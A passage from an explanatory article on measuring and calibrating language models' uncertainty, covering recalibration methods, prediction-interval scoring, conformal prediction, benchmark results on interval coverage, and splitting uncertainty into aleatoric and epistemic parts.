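| Best graph network on activations, by AUROC | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text classifier reading the whole trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Same classifier with chunk structure added | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The trade-off between discrimination and calibration looks slight in the paper's own results, although the paper stresses it. The last estimator has the best ECE, and its AUROC is within 0.002 of the best, a gap far smaller than the variation between models. It matters more that no estimator's AUROC exceeded 0.672, and that elaborate networks did barely better than simple ones. At that level, many wrong answers rank above right ones, which limits how well any rule for declining to answer can work. Part of the reason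 is that the estimators had to work on datasets they had never seen. A builder with graded answers from the actual application might do better.

### Choosing a signal

No signal is best in every setting, so it makes sense to collect a few hundred graded answers of the kind the system will give in use, compute each candidate signal on them, and compare the signals' AUROC and Brier scores after recalibration. Reading the wrong answers with the highest confidence scores is also useful, because users will accept those.

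For a closed frontier model, the stated percentage is the obvious first method to try. If the percentages are mostly high or rank answers badly, sampling is the next, and small models are likely to need it from the start. When a question has one right answer and a confident error would be harmful, it is better to take some of the samples from other companies' models. A team that runs its own model can use token probabilities for short answers without running the model again, and can train a probe if it has the labels.

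Averaging two signals without labels may help or hurt. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with sample agreement, AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither change was statistically reliable.

Programs and long agent tasks need a different method, because two correct programs may share hardly any text. Zhang and colleagues record the model's stated confidence and the outcome for each past task. For a new task, they find the 50 past tasks most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculate the share that succeeded. They also show the model this record, ask it to restate its confidence, and average its answer with that share. In tests on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method's AUROC matched or beat that of ten-sample agreement in 23 of 24 comparisons, with each answer generated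 only once. The comparison slightly favours the method, because it uses hundreds or thousands of graded outcomes and sampling uses none. But many organisations already grade such tasks by running tests or reviewing the work.

### Recalibrating without losing the ranking

A signal that ranks answers well may still be useless as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person ranks the answers perfectly but is enormously overconfident. Recalibration fixes this by replacing each score with how often answers with that score are right.

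Suppose a builder grades 200 answers from a system that only ever states 99%, 95% or 90%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 95% | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

On these answers, ECE falls from 0.33 to zero and the Brier score from 0.328 to 0.188. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the answers has not changed. Scores of 90% and 99%, which looked practically the same to a user, now appear as 30% and 85%. The improvement will be smaller on new answers, so the builder should measure it on graded answers not used in the fit.

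Real signals take many values, with few graded answers at each, so the observed accuracy at each value is noisy. With 50 answers, the 30% in the last row has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points; with ten, it would be 14.5. Histogram binning, which gives each bin its observed frequency, can therefore rank a higher score below a lower one by chance. Isotonic regression prevents this by merging neighbouring groups that are out of order. If six of ten answers scored 92% are right and five of ten scored 93% are right, both groups get 55%. Merging leaves the groups tied, and a small sample can produce many ties.

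Platt scaling is usually the safer choice for a modest sample, because it fits only two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original confidence and $p'$ is the recalibrated one. If $a$ is positive, a higher $p$ gives a higher $p'$, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. If $a$ is negative, higher confidence went with lower accuracy on the graded answers, and the builder should find out why before using the signal. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the builder needs to cap them first, for instance at 0.5% and 99.5%. The formula allows only a limited range of curve shapes, so isotonic regression may fit better when there are thousands of graded answers.

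Using one curve for all topics leaves the ranking unchanged, even where it is wrong. Assistant A, which gives 70% for both geography and tax law, needs a separate curve for each. Separate curves keep the order within each topic but move the topics relative to each other, which in this case raises the AUROC. Each curve needs its own graded answers, so it makes sense to split topics only where their accuracies clearly differ.

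The grades need checking too, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error in their trivia test and found that automatic matching had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. They also dropped one disputed question. These changes raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. A curve fitted to the uncorrected grades would have lowered its confidence because of mistakes it had not made.

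## Giving numerical forecasts intervals of the right width

The recalibration described above works on answers that are either right or wrong. A forecast of next year's inflation is almost always off by some amount, so the user needs a prediction interval to see how large the error is likely to be. Some models already add a range without being asked. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, and the model answered about 4.76 million, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gave no probability for that range, so a reader could not tell how often such ranges should contain the true value.

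Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, so 90% intervals should have a coverage of 90%. A range from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome, so forecasters also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the goal as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Like ECE, coverage is an average over many cases, so it can be perfect even when individual intervals are much too wide or too narrow.

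### One width for salt and umbrellas

Suppose a shop forecasts next week's sales of each product. For half the products, such as salt, sales vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 units. For the other half, such as umbrellas, the standard deviation is 20 units. The forecasts are right on average, and the errors are normally distributed.

If the shop puts the same range of plus or minus 25.6 around every forecast, the ranges contain 90% of outcomes overall. For salt, 25.6 units is 12.8 standard deviations, so the range contains practically every outcome, and whoever orders the salt will plan for much larger swings than occur. For umbrellas, it is only 1.28 standard deviations, so the range contains 80% of outcomes, and whoever orders them will see twice as many misses as a 90% range implies.

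A correct 90% range for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, or plus or minus 3.3 for salt and 32.9 for umbrellas. Overall coverage is again 90%, so an evaluator who looked only at coverage would rate the two methods equally.

### The Winkler interval score

The statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score in 1972 that does tell them apart. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated probability of $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, the score is the width plus a penalty for missing:

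$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. An interval from 40 to 60 scores 20 if the outcome is 55, and 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 if the outcome is 63.

The Winkler score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best average score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the top of a 90% interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount when the outcome lies above the top. These two effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the top is 5%. The same argument applies at the bottom, so the best interval leaves 5% of the forecaster's probability on each side.

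For the shop, the fixed range is 51.2 units wide. It never misses on salt, but on umbrellas it misses one time in five, by 9.5 units on average, which adds 20 × 0.2 × 9.5 = 38 to the average score.

| | Fixed range (±25.6) | Varied ranges (±3.3 and ±32.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, salt | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Coverage, umbrellas | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage, overall | 90% | 90% |
| Mean width | 51.2 | 36.2 |
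| Mean Winkler score, salt | 51.2 | 8.3 |
| Mean Winkler score, umbrellas | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| Mean Winkler score, overall | 70.2 | 45.4 |

No other single width would have done better than 70.2 on this mix of products, because 25.6 already leaves 5% of all the errors on each side. The whole improvement to 45.4 comes from telling salt and umbrellas apart, and corresponds to the resolution that assistant B gained over assistant A.

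Most of the gain comes from salt, where the fixed range was far too wide. The umbrella score improves by only 8%, even though umbrella coverage rises from 80% to 90%. So the score worsens only slightly when an interval is moderately too narrow, and an evaluator who cares about missed outcomes should report coverage by group alongside the score.

When the quantities being forecast differ greatly in size, the largest ones dominate the average score. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the outcome and of both ends of the interval before scoring. An interval from 50 to 200 then has the same width as one from 50 million to 200 million, and missing by a factor of two adds the same penalty in both cases.

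### Models that predict a width for each case

A statistical model can learn the widths from past errors. One way is to have it output two numbers for each case, a forecast and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and train it to minimise

$$\ln \sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $e$ is the forecast error. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution without its constant. With an error of 20, a predicted $\sigma$ of 2 costs 50.7 and a predicted $\sigma$ of 20 costs 3.5. With an error of 1, the costs are 0.8 and 3.0. The model therefore does best by predicting a large $\sigma$ for umbrellas and a small one for salt. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is one value for both. The predicted variance combines chance in the outcome with whatever the model doesn't know.

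A normal distribution is symmetric, which makes it a poor fit for many forecasts. A start-up's revenue, for example, can't fall below zero but might rise tenfold. Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. The model instead predicts quantiles directly, such as the 95% quantile, which the outcome has a 95% chance of staying below. To learn this quantile, the model is trained with a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when outcomes exceed the prediction 5% of the time. A second output for the 5% quantile gives the lower end of a 90% interval. The Winkler score for that interval is 20 times the sum of the two outputs' penalties, so training minimises the same score that is later used to evaluate the model.

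*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training, to predict a set of quantiles for each answer. Its interval is wide when the quantiles are far apart. With many quantiles, an evaluator can average the quantile loss over all levels. Twice that average is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses for weather forecasts.

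With a language model, a builder can also ask for the ends of the interval directly, ask for a full probability distribution, or sample the forecast many times and take quantiles of the samples. For a set of samples, the CRPS is their average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from one another (counting each sample's zero distance from itself), and lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of samples 3, 4 and 8 and an outcome of 5. Their score is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89, whereas three copies of the closest guess, 4, would score 1. The spread-out set scores better even though its samples are further from the outcome on average. Park and colleagues built a training reward from this score because rewarding each sample for its own squared error pushes the samples together even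 when the model ought to be uncertain.

How well a language model's stated interval widths track its errors seems to depend on the subject. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and o4-mini for full probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a given level of blood mercury. The models' stated standard deviations were a good guide to their errors on health statistics, but not a reliable one on company funding or salaries. Changing the prompt, temperature or reasoning effort made little difference. These models are now old, but the design is useful because randomly combining conditions produces statistics that few documents on the web will have reported.

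### How often models' own ranges contain the outcome

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, is the broadest test of stated intervals on newer models. It has 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles, such as how large the 2025 silver supply deficit would be, with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main setting, each of 11 models could search an archive of about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval.

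None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is a little over one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall, though it could explain the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4. Not every question was a true forecast. One published example was about the climate finance that rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, which negotiators had settled in November 2024.

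Models with similar coverage can have different faults. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes, about the same as GPT-5.4's, but had a clearly better log interval score, which suggests that they were better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals covered 68% of outcomes, even though they were fairly wide.

Coverage fell as the numbers grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the true answer more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' less than half. Some of this drop comes from sorting questions by the true answer, which nobody knows in advance, because outcomes that turn out surprisingly large are more likely to land in the top group and to exceed their intervals. But the groups span whole powers of ten, so this probably explains only a small part of the drop.

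Coverage also fell as the model searched more, from about 86% on questions where it stopped after one round to 65% where it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searches are a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of error, which seems right. Because the number of searches is known before the answer goes out, a developer could use it to help set the interval's width.

All 11 models gave wider intervals when their forecasts were further off, which is the most important property for users, but the strength of the relationship varied considerably. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true answer. When the true answer is much smaller than the forecast, both ratios become large together, even if the model's interval width was unrelated to the question's difficulty. Dividing by the model's own median forecast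 would avoid most of this problem.

Models give better intervals when the prompt states the confidence level they should aim for. GPT-5.4's ranges covered 68.2% of outcomes when the prompt requested a range with no confidence level, and 75.3% when it specified 90%. Opus 4.6 went from 67.0% to 73.6%, and both models' log interval scores improved by about a third. The lower figures don't strictly show overconfidence, because a range without a stated level has no correct coverage, but they do show that users who requested only "a range" would get one that covered the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

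Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse coverage. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. The larger models did better, with 42.6% coverage for Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Haiku 4.5.

The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. Hobor and colleagues' main test did not let models search, and many of its questions concern obscure subgroups. The researchers also asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually covers only sampling error, so some models may have given the margin of error of an imagined survey instead of their own uncertainty. It is safer to ask for a low value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one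 and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

The studies also found different effects of reasoning effort. In QuantSightBench, raising it from low to high increased Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but left GPT-5.1's between 76% and 78%, and Hobor and colleagues found no consistent effect. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to be the newest models with published interval tests. Newer generations did better than older ones in QuantSightBench, so current models may well come closer to 90%.

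### Why coverage stalls

A model asked for more certainty should give wider intervals. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when the target rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough, so the share of true values inside the intervals was further below the target at 95% than at 80%.

For older, smaller models, asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Averaged over the models, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, coverage was 63% at a 90% target, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

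Epstein and colleagues explain the stall with what they call a perception tunnel. They suppose that the model's knowledge implies a full distribution over possible answers, but that on each query the model builds its interval from a random slice of that distribution, as if the slice were the whole. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the probability, a 99% interval contains 99% of the slice, so its real coverage is $0.99\beta$, and asking for a higher confidence level cannot raise coverage above $\beta$.

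With $\beta$ = 0.65, the theory predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three targets, fairly close to GPT-4o mini's actual coverage. But assuming that GPT-4o mini ignored the number in the prompt and always gave the same range would fit the results about as well.

The theory implies a remedy if the slice moves at random from one query to the next. A builder can ask for the 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. With $\beta$ = 0.65, the lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution, so their 5th percentile is also the 5th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works under their assumptions, but their experiments use other corrections. The remedy would fail when the model gives nearly the same narrow range every time,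 as it might with a fixed misconception like the wrong year for the bridge.

One result suggests that GPT-4o mini had more information about its uncertainty than its stated ranges conveyed. When Epstein and colleagues built the intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible exponent, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three targets. The Winkler score got worse at the 90% target but improved at the two higher ones.

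### Conformal adjustment step by step

A builder who has past forecasts with known outcomes can use them to correct the widths directly. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for doing this with a guarantee on coverage. The version below, split conformal prediction, needs forecasts with known outcomes that were not used to build the system.

1. For each of $n$ past forecasts, divide the error by the half-width of the stated interval. A ratio of 1 means that the outcome fell exactly on the edge.
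2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Compute $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and take the $k$-th smallest ratio. Call it $q$.
4. For each new forecast, multiply the stated half-width by $q$.

With 99 past forecasts and a 90% target, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.4, a stated range of 40 to 60 becomes 26 to 74, and one of 49 to 51 becomes 47.6 to 52.4.

The guarantee assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. The new case's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The adjusted interval contains the outcome whenever that ratio is no larger than $q$, and the chance of this is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its errors are not normally distributed.

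The interval is infinite if $k$ is larger than $n$, so a finite interval needs at least 9 past forecasts for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for their 95% intervals, which is too few by this rule. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past forecasts a builder might have, so the long-run coverage of one particular adjusted system can differ from the target. With 99 past forecasts and a 90% target, it is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

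Coverage for each product depends on whether the adjustment multiplies the intervals' widths or adds to them. Suppose a model correctly gives wider ranges for umbrellas than for salt, but makes both half as wide as they should be, at plus or minus 1.6 for salt and 16.4 for umbrellas, so that each covers 59% of outcomes. Doubling both widths restores the correct ranges and 90% coverage for each product. Epstein and colleagues add the same amount to both ends of every interval. Here that amount would be about 9.2, giving plus or minus 10.8 for salt and 25.6 for umbrellas. Overall coverage would be the intended 90%, but coverage would again be nearly 100% for salt and 80% for umbrellas.

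Adding a constant is reasonable for FermiEval, where all the answers are exponents on one scale. It brought coverage close to the target for every model tested and, at the 99% target, cut GPT-4o mini's Winkler score from 238 to 109. Hobor and colleagues had answers ranging from fractions to thousands, and instead multiplied each stated width by a factor. Their factors were mostly between 2 and 5, and they describe the intervals as two to five times wider. But they apply the factor to the full width on each side of the estimate, so by their own formula most of the new intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide, which may reflect the uncertainty accurately but be of little use.

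Multiplying all the stated widths by the same factor preserves any information they carry about difficulty. But if the model chose its widths without regard to difficulty, the larger widths will be just as arbitrary.

### Why the guarantee is an average

The 90% in the conformal guarantee is a share of all cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a blood-pressure drug. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and the guarantee would still hold, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal coverage. Each patient wants conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance that the range is right for someone with their age, history and symptoms.

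Earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman had shown that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If patients differ in a continuous measurement, such as blood mercury, the new patient's exact value has almost certainly never occurred before. Outcomes at that value might be quite unlike outcomes at neighbouring ones, and no finite amount of data can rule this out. A method that guarantees 95% coverage at every value, whatever the data are like, must therefore give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every such value.

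Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to give every patient a 99.5% interval. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell within one tenth of the patients, the miss rate there would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. These intervals are very wide, but the main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every possible subgroup of that size with an essentially smaller expected width.

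These results concern guarantees that hold for any data, so they still leave a builder some options. If nearby cases behave similarly, methods that use local data approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. A builder can also guarantee coverage for a limited collection of subgroups chosen beforehand. The shop only needs to run the four steps separately for salt and umbrellas, with enough past forecasts of each. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews many later attempts to move beyond the marginal guarantee, all subject to the same limits.

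Forecasts pose a further difficulty because the assumption of exchangeability fails when conditions change. Intervals calibrated in a calm year will be too narrow for a crisis. *TEMPER* (2026), which proposes a time-series forecasting model, gives a small example. The model's 90% intervals covered 54% of outcomes, and conformal adjustment based on earlier periods raised this to 83%. Simply doubling the widths gave 92% and a better interval score. However, there were only 24 test cases, so the difference between 83% and 92% is two forecasts, and the doubling factor looked best on the same cases used to evaluate it.

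Tracking coverage over time is a simple way to check whether intervals are too wide in some periods and too narrow in others. To measure this local error, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes coverage in a moving window of 100 forecasts and takes the root mean square of its distance from the target. With a 90% target, a system that alternated between equally long stretches of 100% and 80% coverage would meet the target on average but have a local error of about 10 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have a local error of about 3 points by chance.

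### A near tie with professional forecasters

Coverage was poor in these tests even though AI systems now forecast well. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

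In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus also compared the teams by type of question. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on 21 numerical questions. A year earlier, they had trailed by 23.2 on numerical questions. The change is striking because it is on the type of question that depends most on interval width, although Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples.

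The bot team differs from the single models in QuantSightBench, and from one assistant asked for one range, in ways that should improve the widths of its intervals. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel, builds a full distribution for each numerical question, and combines several runs. Metaculus then averages the ten bots' distributions. If one bot forecasts 40 to 50 and another 60 to 70, the average covers both ranges, so the team's forecast gets wider when overconfident bots' forecasts differ.

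A good average score is some evidence that a team's intervals were about the right width. Metaculus scores numerical forecasts by the logarithm of the probability density they assigned to the actual outcome, so a team whose intervals were regularly far too narrow or far too wide would lose points. The bots' widths are therefore unlikely to have been much worse than the professionals' overall, unless the bots made up for it with better central estimates.

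But equal scores don't imply equal coverage. For the umbrellas, ranges of plus or minus 25.6 and plus or minus 42 both have an average Winkler score of 89.2, but the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers 96%. Two forecasters could tie with these ranges even though one is overconfident and the other too cautious. We also can't tell from a tie whether either side is calibrated. In the spring round, about two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the forecasts for them had no width.

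Averages can also hide performance at the extremes. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity demand, a correction to the predicted distribution improved the average CRPS by only 1.2%, but it improved the score for the 1% quantile by 14%, and that quantile matters a good deal to people who have to keep the power supply running.

A builder with a few hundred graded forecasts can check the widths by sorting the forecasts into four groups, from the narrowest stated interval to the widest, and computing coverage in each. If coverage is 60% in the narrowest group and 98% in the widest, the model exaggerates the differences in uncertainty between questions. If coverage is higher in the narrowest group than in the widest, the model varies its widths too little. The builder can also compare the model's Winkler score with that of a simple rule,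 such as the same percentage either side of every forecast, with the percentage chosen on separate data to give 90% coverage. If the model's own widths, adjusted to the same coverage, score no better than that rule, they don't help the user see which forecasts are less certain.

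## Finding out why an answer is uncertain

An interval of the right width, or a well-calibrated 50%, shows users how much to doubt an answer but not what they can do about it. A user can look up when a minor bridge in Portugal opened, but can only wait to find out whether the central bank will cut rates before June. More evidence or training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome.

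### Two coins at 50%

Suppose one coin is fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A forecaster who has seen neither coin land should give heads a 50% chance on both. Now suppose the forecaster can win $10 by calling the next toss correctly, and can pay to see a practice toss of the same coin first. With the fair coin, the practice toss is worthless, because the chance of winning stays at 50%. With the trick coin, it raises the chance of winning to 100%, so it is worth up to $5.

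The law of total variance separates the two cases. Let $Y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $\theta$ be the coin's own chance of landing heads, which the forecaster may not know. Then:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the variance that would remain if the forecaster knew $\theta$, averaged over the values $\theta$ might have. The epistemic term is how much the prediction would vary across those values. For a coin, $\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)$ is $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $E[Y \mid \theta]$ is $\theta$. The fair coin's $\theta$ is known to be 0.5, so its aleatoric term is 0.25 and its epistemic term is 0. The trick coin's $\theta$ is either 0 or 1. Its outcome has no variance once $\theta$ is known, so its aleatoric term is 0. Its $\theta$ is always 0.5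 away from the average, so its epistemic term is 0.5² = 0.25.

The entropy version has the same structure:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{E[H(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H(Y)$ is the total entropy of the prediction, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats for both coins. The expected entropy is what would remain on average if $\theta$ were known. The mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ is how much knowing $\theta$ would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. It is also how much one more observation is expected to reveal about $\theta$, as Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. One toss of the trick coin reveals 0.69 nats, which is everything there is to learn about it.

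Most real uncertainty is a mixture. A bent coin whose $\theta$ could equally well be anything from 0 to 1 also has a 50% chance of heads:

| Coin | Variance: aleatoric + epistemic | Entropy: aleatoric + epistemic | Value of a practice toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 + 0 | 0.69 + 0 | $0 |
| Bent, bias unknown | 0.17 + 0.08 | 0.50 + 0.19 | $1.67 |
| Double-headed or double-tailed | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 0.69 | $5 |

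A calibration test cannot distinguish the fair, bent and trick coins. If the forecaster says 50% for many coins of any one type, half of them land heads and the Brier score is 0.25. The types differ only when the same coin is tossed again. The chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin, 33% for the bent one and 50% for the trick coin. A system that reports one probability per answer therefore leaves out the information the user needs to decide whether to keep looking.

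### Varying the model

The standard way to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is to train several models on the same data and collect each one's probabilities for the same question. The average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part. The entropy of their pooled prediction minus that average estimates the epistemic part, which is zero if the models all give the same probabilities.

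Training several large language models costs too much for most builders, so researchers look for substitutes. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model), changing only the random seed. On trivia questions, disagreement among the adapters detected errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama 3 8B and 0.498 for Gemma 3 27B. The adapters share almost all their weights, so they probably have nearly the same gaps in knowledge.

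In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used the variance version because they considered the mutual information impractical to compute at this scale. They approximated the epistemic term by how sharply a token's probability would change if the model's parameters shifted slightly. They tracked this quantity and two aleatoric ones through the written reasoning of five small models, and predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. On its own, the epistemic measure did slightly worse than the aleatoric ones. It can therefore help predict errors, but these results give no evidence that it detects missing knowledge in particular.

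Jayasekera and colleagues study prompts that contain worked examples. They add invented inputs, let the model fill in the outcomes, and measure how uncertain it still is about the original question. In a consistent Bayesian model, extra data can on average remove only epistemic uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is therefore an upper limit on the aleatoric part, and the reduction is a lower limit on the epistemic part. Language models are not consistent in this sense because reordering the examples changes their predictions. The method averages over shuffled orders to bring them closer.

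### Varying the question

For a closed model, varying the question is easier. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use one model to write several clarified versions of a question and a second model to answer each version several times. They then apply the entropy formula with the clarification in place of $\theta$.

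The question "When did the series The Office end?" has two readings, because the American series ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003. If both readings are equally likely and the model always answers each correctly, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it from disagreement between the readings. The question about the bridge has only one reading. Its ten sampled answers, split six, three and one, have an entropy of 0.90 nats, all of it within that reading. Hou and colleagues count disagreement between readings as aleatoric uncertainty and the entropy within a reading as roughly epistemic.

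The test used GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked which questions have several readings. Disagreement between clarifications detected the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, which does not separate the sources of uncertainty. Using the annotators' own clarifications raised the AUROC to 0.898. The hard part was mostly thinking of the readings, some of which only become apparent from a Wikipedia page or two.

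Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that an ambiguity score based on answers still partly reflects the model's ignorance. If a model knows only about the American series and answers 2013 for both readings, the disagreement is zero, though the question is just as ambiguous. The score can also be too high, when two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads to different answers. Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. They generate clarifications, merge those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the remaining readings, in some versions weighted by plausibility. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to Canadian or Australian money, but if the American reading gets 90% of the weight and one other gets 10%, the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

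The best version of the method had a mean AUROC of 0.633 over three benchmarks, against 0.609 for methods that use answers, and needed only 1/26 to 1/4 as many output tokens. The reduction in tokens is more impressive than the accuracy, since an AUROC of 0.633 is a poor basis for interrupting a user with a question.

Ignoring the answers can also lead a system to ask unnecessary clarifying questions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can refer to the height of the tip or of the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same building either way. Nahum and colleagues rightly point out that the difference could matter later in the conversation, but an assistant that asked about it first would be tiresome. Listing the readings is a good way to find ambiguity, but to decide whether to ask about it, a system still has to check whether the readings lead to different answers.

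A paraphrase, unlike a clarification, is supposed to leave the meaning unchanged. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording of a trivia question with one answer to each of six wordings. Using six wordings raised GPT-3.5's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.790 to 0.849. For someone who already samples several answers, the only extra work is writing the paraphrases.

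Splitting the variance between and within paraphrases takes more care, because with only a few samples per paraphrase, the answers will differ between paraphrases by chance. Cox and colleagues estimate that, with four samples for each of three paraphrases, 25% of the variance would be between paraphrases even if the model ignored wording completely. The measured shares were 38% for the base version of Llama 2 and 41% for the chat version, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording is noise. The same problem affects any of these splits when there are few samples.

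### Reading the pattern of sampled answers

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers to each question. When the answers vary a lot, they have a second model read all ten and name the cause, instead of using a formula. For example, when a model is asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers give Robert Borden and mention that he served until July, while others give Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July. The model evidently has the facts, and its answers differ because "in 1920" could refer to either part of the year.

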